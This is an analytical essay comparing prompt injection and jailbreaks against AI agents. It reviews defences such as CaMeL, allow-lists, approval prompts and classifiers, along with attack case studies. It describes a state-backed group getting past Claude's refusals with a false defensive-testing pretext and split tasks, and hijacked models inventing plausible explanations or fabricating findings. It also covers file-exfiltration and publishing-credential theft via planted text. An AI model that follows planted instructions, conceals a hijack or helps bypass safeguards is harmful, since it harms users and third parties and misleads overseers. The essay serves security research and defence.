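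The attackers also had advantages that someone planting a single email would lack. For example, their search against the detectors used the confidence scores the detectors returned after each attempt. A real attacker would need a private copy of the same product to practise on, which is often easy to get.

The two jailbreak defences did no better than the ten injection defences, though the tests were too different for a fair comparison. Nasr and colleagues did not test harm classifiers like Anthropic's; all four detectors they attacked were built to detect planted commands. They also left out systems that commit an agent to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the design of those systems would have blocked most of the attacks.

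### What defenders have done since

Nasr and colleagues argue that training against attacks gives real robustness only if developers keep optimising new attacks during training. *IH-Challenge* does this, and Milad Nasr and Kai Xiao co-wrote both papers. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack the resulting model, with a bounty of about $510 for most combinations of model and task type. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the newly trained version. When a second copy of the model checked each reply for violations, the rate fell to 7.1%.

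That is a real improvement against people who could adapt, but a persistent attacker still succeeds. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate kept rising, though more slowly with the monitor added.

Harm classifiers have had mixed results against adaptive attacks. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that every system it had tested could be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). In February 2026, the institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

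The strongest recent results for defenders come from tests against attacks that don't adapt. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research group FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 designed by experts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five fields covering various weapons and computer hacking.

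| Model, July 2026 | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 expert jailbreaks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Timm and colleagues recommend layered screening of the prompt, the model's reasoning and its reply. They excluded any method that adjusts its attack to the model's responses, including GCG and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, so the zero success rates show only that common attack recipes no longer work on the best-defended models.

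A model that is easy to jailbreak may still be fairly hard to hijack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their successful injections, Grok 4 resisted them about as well as the GPT models did, and only the Claude family did better. Its successor, Grok 4.5, was the easiest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. The comparison is loose because the versions differ, but we would expect this result if the two kinds of defence rely on different signals.

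## Limits on what a forced output can do

Neither training nor filtering stops every attack, so some defences limit what a model's output can do, in case the model has been hijacked. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the principle behind most of them: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. Researchers can test such limits without finding a working attack. *Bounded Agents* (2026), for example, assumes that the model has already written the attacker's tool call and tests whether the surrounding software carries it out.

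### Why narrow targets are easier to block

A thief who attacks a banking agent has to get one particular account number into one particular tool. The injection's wording can vary endlessly, but the account number can't, and a program can compare it with a list. Let S be the attacker's target set, as before, and let A be all the outputs that the software is willing to carry out:

P(harm | x) = sum of p(y | x) over all y in both S and A

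If the thief's account isn't on the list, no output is in both sets, so the probability is zero for every prompt x. A better search doesn't help, because it can change only p(y | x).

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a detector with a 99% success rate is useless in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. An exact comparison against the list leaves no such gap if the list is correct and every payment goes through the check.

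The argument works only if the harm requires that value. If any wrong payment would satisfy a saboteur, S is much larger, and some of it will be in A.

### Lists, privileges and links

An allow-list for recipients is the simplest such check. If a calendar agent can invite only people in the user's contacts, the planted invitation to visitor@example.org fails. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes an email assistant that can write freely to trusted recipients but needs a person's approval to write to anyone else.

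The full rule is that an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted text, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, or it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should be supervised.

The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its job requires. If an agent has no payment tool, a forced payment call is just text. But modest privileges can be combined to do harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that can only find and move files. An injection could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

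Web addresses are harder to control because an address can carry stolen data, and software may load it before anyone clicks. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, explains that Slack and Discord preview any link posted in a chat by fetching it. A hijacked chatbot could leak data just by posting a link, unless its developer switches previews off.

According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if that exact address is in an index of those a crawler has found on the public web. The crawler has no access to anyone's conversations, so an address with a user's private data attached is unlikely to be in the index. If an address isn't there, the agent tries another site or the user gets a warning. OpenAI says a list of trusted sites isn't enough because many trusted sites redirect visitors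 elsewhere.

In principle, an attacker could still publish one page for each letter of the alphabet and have the agent load them in an order that spells out a secret. OpenAI also tries to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. When it detects such a transfer, it either blocks it or shows the user the exact information and asks for confirmation.

### Asking a person

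A useful confirmation request shows the values that matter, such as the payee, the account number and the amount, but it protects users only if they read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experiment replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

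Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approvals with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. A shell command is also harder to judge than the name of a payee. Still, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they seem to consider a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones.

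The software must also carry out exactly what the person approved. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), trusted software computes a keyed fingerprint of the complete request, including the recipient, the channel and the version of any attached document. A separate program, the only one that can perform the action, recomputes the fingerprint just before acting. If a hijacked agent changes the recipient after approval, the fingerprints differ and the program rejects the request.

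### One payment through CaMeL

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs for agents, several of which fix the agent's actions before it reads anything untrusted. In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and calls tools without reading untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text, and the privileged model refers to the results by variable name without seeing their contents.

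This stops a planted line from adding new actions, but not from changing the values in planned ones. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can get the quarantined model to return a different address.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich addressed this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) with a system called CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". Take the plumber's bill again, and suppose that the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file. An attacker has replaced the account number in the file and added an order to transfer the user's savings as well. CaMeL's privileged model might write a program like this:

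```python
bill = read_file("plumber-bill.txt")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", bill)
amount = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount due", bill)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=amount)
```

The payment then goes through these steps:

1. The privileged model writes the whole program from the user's request, before anything opens the file.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It tags the contents of the bill with their source and with who is allowed to read them.
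3. The quarantined model reads the bill and returns an account number and an amount. The order to transfer the savings has no effect, because the program contains only one payment. The worst the attacker can do is change the two values.
4. The interpreter gives both values the bill's tags, since they were derived from it.
5. Before calling the payment tool, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

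Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, write one such policy as a formula:

always: call_send_money ⇒ not (recipient_tainted or amount_tainted)

A value is tainted if it came from an untrusted source. Both values here are tainted, so the interpreter stops the payment, and the system can ask the user to approve it.

The policy would also stop a genuine bill, because it checks only whether the account number came from a source that the user trusts, not whether the account belongs to the plumber. The payment could go ahead automatically if the user had typed in the account number and the amount. With a saved list of payees, the recipient would be trusted but the amount would still come from the bill, so the user would need a looser policy, perhaps with a spending limit.

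### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in its original AgentDojo tests, with comparable task performance. Later tests found a larger loss of performance. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies on and off. They also combined each task with nine attacks, though some of CaMeL's runs under attack didn't finish. They built their own agent, Randori, on a formally verified interpreter.

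| Agent | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 67% | 71% | 5 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 38% | 38% | 0 |
| Randori | 75% | 65% | 2 |

The policies roughly halved the number of completed tasks and stopped the last five attacks. Planning first had already stopped most of the attacks, because about two-thirds of the task-and-attack combinations required an action that would normally never appear in the plan. But these attacks were ready-made. An attacker who knew the design would concentrate on the quarantined model, because without policies, protection against a changed account number depends on that model not being fooled.

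The plan did not stop two of the five attacks. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran.

Garby and colleagues also cite a test in which CaMeL completed only 7 of 21 AgentDojo Slack tasks with its policies on. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL also used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task, and *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than lighter defences.

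Even without policies, CaMeL completes fewer tasks, partly because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before the output is known. Stronger models do this better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on teams of agents doing professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

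The policies cause the remaining task failures, and a better model can't fix these, because some tasks require exactly what the policy forbids. When Randori's planner writes the program, before reading any untrusted data, it can explicitly approve a particular use of that data, such as paying the account named in a certain file. This recovers some of the lost tasks but also lets some attacks succeed. Both successful attacks on Randori replaced the contents of a file that the user had told it to use for a payment. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was the same case. In the other, the agent only quoted a hotel review word for word, but AgentDojo's checker counted the quoted text as a successful attack.

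### Gaps between the protected parts

Origin tags protect only the part of a system that keeps track of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to also send the data to an outside email address. The database agent and the coordinator both kept to their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planner read the instruction and added the email to its plan.

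Multi-CaMeL passes instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed slightly fewer tasks than separate CaMeL agents.

Garby and colleagues also found leaks inside the interpreter. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays unchanged and CaMeL doesn't tag it as private, even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low. An attacker could exploit this only if the planner wrote such a program. Garby and colleagues proved that their own interpreter doesn't have this kind of leak.

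*CaMeLoT* adds a check before the program runs. It maps every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a policy. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which tries to repair the program.

### Permitted but wrong

All these checks compare an action with a rule, and an action can satisfy the rule and still be wrong. If the user's landlord and plumber are both approved payees, a forged bill could send the plumber's money to the landlord. A dishonest supplier who is already approved can ask for too much. Ma and Schmid, whose system reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 0.64%, warn that an overly coarse policy may still permit an action on the wrong person or object.

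Free text is even harder to check, because the attacker will accept many wordings and a program has no single value to look for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that has to send the day's schedule to the user's boss. The plan fixes the recipient, but a line planted in the calendar can change the message. An email to the right colleague could also ask them to approve something dangerous, and a summary shown only to the user could be false.

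Some tools also lack arguments that a policy can interpret. An agent that operates a computer through its screen clicks at a pair of coordinates, and the same click might close a window or delete a file. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner prepare for every screen it could predict. The average program had about 40 branches, compared with 4 on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the protected agent kept 57% of the unprotected agent's performance with five attempts at each task and 28% with one.

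An attacker could not add steps to these plans but could influence which branch the agent took. Most plans included a step for closing cookie notices, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site.

### Is there an equivalent for refusals?

When a jailbroken chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the text itself is the harm, so software has no later step to block. Nobody can write an allow-list of everything a general chatbot may say. Meta notes that the Rule of Two doesn't cover "attacker uplift", the help an AI system gives someone planning harm. Developers can screen replies before users see them, for example with harm classifiers, or restrict who may use the model. Restricting access can be a blunt measure, as when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer.

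Chatbots with a narrow job are an exception. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest limiting a shop's chatbot to a fixed set of actions, such as giving a link to the customer's last order. A jailbreak could then at most trigger the wrong action. Another of their designs protects a car dealer whose customer tries to talk the chatbot into a large discount. The model turns the customer's message into a database query, and the software deletes the message before the model writes its reply. Both designs give up much of the open-ended conversation that people want from a general chatbot.

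Limits on tools help when a jailbroken agent acts through tools that the provider controls. If someone persuades an agent to attack a company's network, the agent still has to reach that network, and the provider can run the agent in a sandbox that connects only to approved addresses. But the user can copy the attack code and run it elsewhere.

The classifier in Anthropic's coding agent is designed never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets to outsiders. Organisations can add their own prohibitions, which apply even when an employee asks for the action. But a user can switch to another mode or run the command by hand, so these limits are strongest when the provider or employer controls the machine.

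## Is exact control the more dangerous kind in agents?

A forced web address in a chatbot's reply does no harm until somebody clicks on it, but a forced account number in an agent's payment call can move money at once. The argument that output forcing is the more dangerous attack on agents has five premises:

1. Software acts on an agent's output without a person reading it first.
2. The attacker gains only if particular values are right.
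3. Outputs containing those values look ordinary, so refusal training doesn't stop them.
4. The victim is someone else, whose data and permissions the attacker could not otherwise use.
5. One planted text can reach many agents.

If all five hold, a single planted text can rob thousands of strangers, while a jailbreak gives one user one forbidden answer.

The best-known writers on the subject mostly warn about prompt injection rather than exact control. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection and warned that it could affect millions of users. In 2024 Willison called the risks of prompt injection "far more serious" than those of jailbreaking, because injection targets applications rather than the model. Geiping and colleagues come closest to an argument about exactness. They ask whether a user can force a model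 into any behaviour it is technically capable of, and consider the question fairly academic while the model only returns text, but not once it can operate other systems, including robots.

Greshake and colleagues and Willison are mainly comparing a stranger who plants text with a user who types it. Only the premises about particular values and ordinary appearance concern exactness. Either kind of attacker can want either kind of control:

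| | Attacker fixes the values | Attacker fixes only the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger plants the text | Upload the user's files to a certain account | Delete the user's files |
| The user writes the prompt | Run a certain database query | Break into a company's network |

### Acting without a reader

Many agents already act without anyone checking each step. In Claude Code, for example, a classifier now approves most commands. Willison describes an attack on this automatic mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reports that it works 80% of the time. The attack gets Claude Code to unpack an archive and run a program that loads a malicious file from the archive. In a few runs, the model detected the compromise and tried to stop the malicious process, but the automatic mode blocked the cleanup command.

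A user may not be able to tell from an agent's final message that it was hijacked. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a hijacked model may invent a plausible explanation for what it did, and that logs of tool calls are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

Software carries out a jailbroken agent's commands as readily as commands an attacker has forced word for word. Agents are riskier than chatbots because no one reads their output before software acts on it, but that doesn't make either attack worse than the other.

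### When particular values matter

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to output particular values, such as the destination for the data. Willison describes an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that by default can send data only to a short list of web domains, including Anthropic's own. Researchers at Prompt Armor planted text containing an attacker's API key, the string that identifies a customer's account. The text got the agent to upload the user's files with that key, so the files went to an approved domain but into the attacker's account. The theft would presumably have failed if the agent had gotten one character of the key wrong.

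A saboteur often doesn't need to supply an exact value. For example, an agent told to delete its user's files can look up their names. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues suggested that attackers might only have to define a goal and the model would work out the details. Their examples of possible attacks include slanting summaries, hiding facts and making an assistant useless to its owner.

Real attackers have also planted text merely to disrupt a model's work. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a hacking group that put a prompt about nuclear weapons in a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that analyse code. The group presumably hoped that a model would read the prompt and refuse to continue. If so, the exact wording of the refusal wouldn't matter, and the model's refusal training would help the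 attacker.

The premise about values therefore holds for theft, fraudulent payments and phishing, but not for destruction, obstruction and biased advice. The last three can do just as much harm. Willison wrote in 2025 that agents that can change things pose "even nastier risks" than stolen data.

### Harm that looks ordinary

In an example from Willison's 2024 post, a detector trained on jailbreaks might block a request for a napalm recipe told as a grandmother's bedtime story but let through an order to email the latest sales figures to a stranger. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions related to what the agent was already doing. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the planted instruction is to insert a backdoor.

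Models increasingly resist planted instructions, but the number of agents is growing too. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often on the least resistant model as on the most resistant. A planted text would hijack as many actions on the most resistant model as on the least resistant if 17 times as many agents read it.

Harmful work that a user requests can also look ordinary if the user splits it into small enough pieces. A group of hackers did this on a large scale in 2025.

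### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

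The hackers got past Claude's refusals by pretending to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and telling Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software then split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude.

A typical intrusion went like this:

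1. A person entered the name of a target.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems and looked for weaknesses.
3. Claude wrote and tested code to exploit a weakness, and a person approved its use.
4. Once inside, Claude collected login details and worked out which systems each one opened. A person reviewed them and authorised access to the most sensitive systems.
5. Claude searched databases, sorted the contents by their value as intelligence and wrote a summary. A person approved what to take.

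Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In Anthropic's example of the steps up to the first break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

This was goal-level control. Exact control would have been of little use to the hackers, because they didn't know what was inside the networks and so couldn't have chosen Claude's outputs in advance.

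Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. This account comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and could observe only what the group did through it.

In March 2024, Willison knew of no real crime that a jailbreak had made possible and thought the usual result was an embarrassing screenshot. That was a fair description of chatbots at the time, but this campaign began to make it outdated about 18 months later.

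### Other people's data and permissions

The espionage campaign also had victims who had never used Claude, and it gave the hackers data they had no right to. But unlike a hijacked assistant, which already has its user's permissions, Claude had to break in, and as far as Anthropic could confirm, it failed at most of its targets.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against nearly the same combination of properties as Meta's Rule of Two. The post lists more than a dozen products in which people had demonstrated data theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The companies promptly fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the route the data could take out. These cases mostly show what attackers could do and are little evidence of how often criminals do it.

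An attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, caused actual damage. According to the wiki AI Agent Knowledge Base, the attacker put instructions in the title of a GitHub issue, a kind of public bug report. An AI bot that sorted these reports read the title. From there, the attacker stole the credentials for publishing Cline's software and released a malicious version. The attacker could use the bot's permissions just by writing a bug report.

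Hijacking an agent is therefore often a much more direct way to get someone else's data than jailbreaking a model and having it break in. This advantage comes from the agent's permissions, so an attacker who controls only the agent's goal, and not its exact output, has it too.

### One text, many readers

Greshake and colleagues describe several ways for one text to reach many agents. An attacker can put it on a web page and promote the page in search results, hide it in code that other programmers import, or send it by email. They also describe a possible worm, in which an assistant that reads and sends email passes the text on to other people's assistants.

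The Cline attack spread through a malicious release. Only one bot had to read the planted title for everyone who installed that release to be at risk. Jailbreaks can spread too, since thousands of people can copy a working prompt.

A calculation shows how much reach matters compared with persistence. All the figures are invented. Suppose that jailbreaks and planted instructions both succeed 0.5% of the time. If each try is independent, a user who tries a jailbreak 200 times succeeds at least once with this probability:

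1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 63%

If 100,000 agents read a planted text, the expected number of hijacked actions is 100,000 × 0.005 = 500.

A user who wants one answer gains nothing from a second success, so more retries only bring the 63% closer to 100%. But the number of hijacked actions keeps growing as more agents read the text.

Suppose each hijacked action costs its victim $500, for a total of $250,000. The last column shows how much harm one successful jailbreaker would have to do for the two attacks to be equally damaging on average.

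| Situation | Successful jailbreakers, on average | Hijacked actions, on average | Harm per jailbreaker needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user with 200 tries, 100,000 agents | 0.63 | 500 | $390,000 |
| The provider bans the user after 20 tries | 0.095 | 500 | $2.6 million |
| The provider blocks the text after 1,000 agents have read it | 0.63 | 5 | $3,900 |
| 1,000 users with 200 tries each | 633 | 500 | $390 |

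Either attack can cause more harm than the other. Giving a user a recipe they could have found in a library does far less than $390,000 of harm, while a break-in at a large company could do far more.

The provider's reaction time changes the result by a factor of 100. OpenAI's Dane Stuckey described systems for quickly identifying and blocking attack campaigns. Willison sees this as an advantage of a central service, which can monitor all its users for a new attack pattern, though the block comes too late for the first victims. Blocking would also help less against a text that reaches agents run by many different companies.

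The assumption of independent tries matters more for the jailbreak. Suppose instead that each text either always works or never works, and that one in 200 works. A user who repeats the same jailbreak 200 times then has only a 0.5% chance of success, so they have to keep changing the wording. A planted text chosen at random has a 0.5% chance of hijacking all 100,000 agents and otherwise hijacks none. The average is still 500 hijacked agents, but an attacker who has a copy of the agent can test many texts first and plant one that works.

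In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts. Assuming a constant success rate therefore seems reasonable for a crowd trying many different texts, but not for one person repeating the same text.

### More capable models raise the stakes

The harm from a forced payment depends on how much money the agent can move, and a more capable model doesn't make the payment larger. When the attacker supplies only a goal, the harm also depends on how well the model can pursue it.

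AgentHarm, a benchmark from Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), tests agents for direct misuse, in which the user asks for something harmful. Dziemian and colleagues tested planted instructions, so success rates from the two can't show which attack is worse. The rates also don't measure how much damage each success does, since a forged calendar entry and a stolen customer database could each count as one success.

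Tests of hacking ability give a better idea of how much harm one success could do. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, AISI had tested OpenAI's models on a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into this network in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

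Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

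The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result estimates how much hacking ability a perfect jailbreak would release. Actual jailbreaks often release less, because they make a model worse at its task. The simulation was also easier than a real attack in some ways, since no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

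Tests on real software and hardware show a smaller but still large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". This criterion defines danger in terms of what a model can do when the user controls only its goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at launch, and the AI Security Institute considers its own results consistent with that rating.

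Stronger models also make a planted goal more dangerous, as Greshake and colleagues predicted. But a planted order to attack a company's network would have to get past both the model's refusals and its training to ignore planted instructions.

How much a jailbreak adds also depends on what people can do without one. Anyone can download an open-weight model and cheaply remove its refusals. On hacking tasks, UK AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in 2025, and the gap was narrower in a later test. Breaking a closed model's refusals therefore puts an attacker some months ahead of what open models allow. That lead may matter more now because capability has risen quickly in 2026. The institute cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will make the same jumps.

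### Worse for whom?

A hijacking is almost always worse for an agent's user than a jailbreak, because the user loses something in a hijacking but is trying to get something in a jailbreak. Exact control doesn't explain this difference, since a user whose files disappear because of a loosely worded instruction may lose more than one who pays a forged bill.

The claim that exact control is worse for the public is much weaker. Many small thefts can together do more harm than a single jailbreak, as in the invented example, but someone who breaks a capable model's refusals can use it to attack hospitals, companies or governments that never used the model. As models become more capable, it would take fewer successful jailbreaks to outweigh the harm from the thefts.

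A single forced action is harder to notice than a long jailbroken operation. The espionage campaign made thousands of requests at its peak, several per second, and Anthropic eventually detected it because the activity persisted. One payment to the wrong account doesn't produce a pattern like that, and the user may see only a summary saying the task went well. But forced actions are easier to detect when the same text hijacks 500 agents of one provider, and a jailbreak may be hard to detect when the attacker needs only one short answer.

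Whether exact control is harder to prevent depends on the defence. Refusal training misses an ordinary-looking payment, but a program can check the account number. In the Claude Cowork attack, the program needed to check whose key the agent was using, but it checked the domain, which all of Anthropic's customers share. By contrast, an instruction to delete some old files contains no suspicious value, and the agent may well have permission to delete them. A stranger's loosely stated goal could therefore be harder to block than an exact one, unless the agent settled on a plan before reading the instruction.
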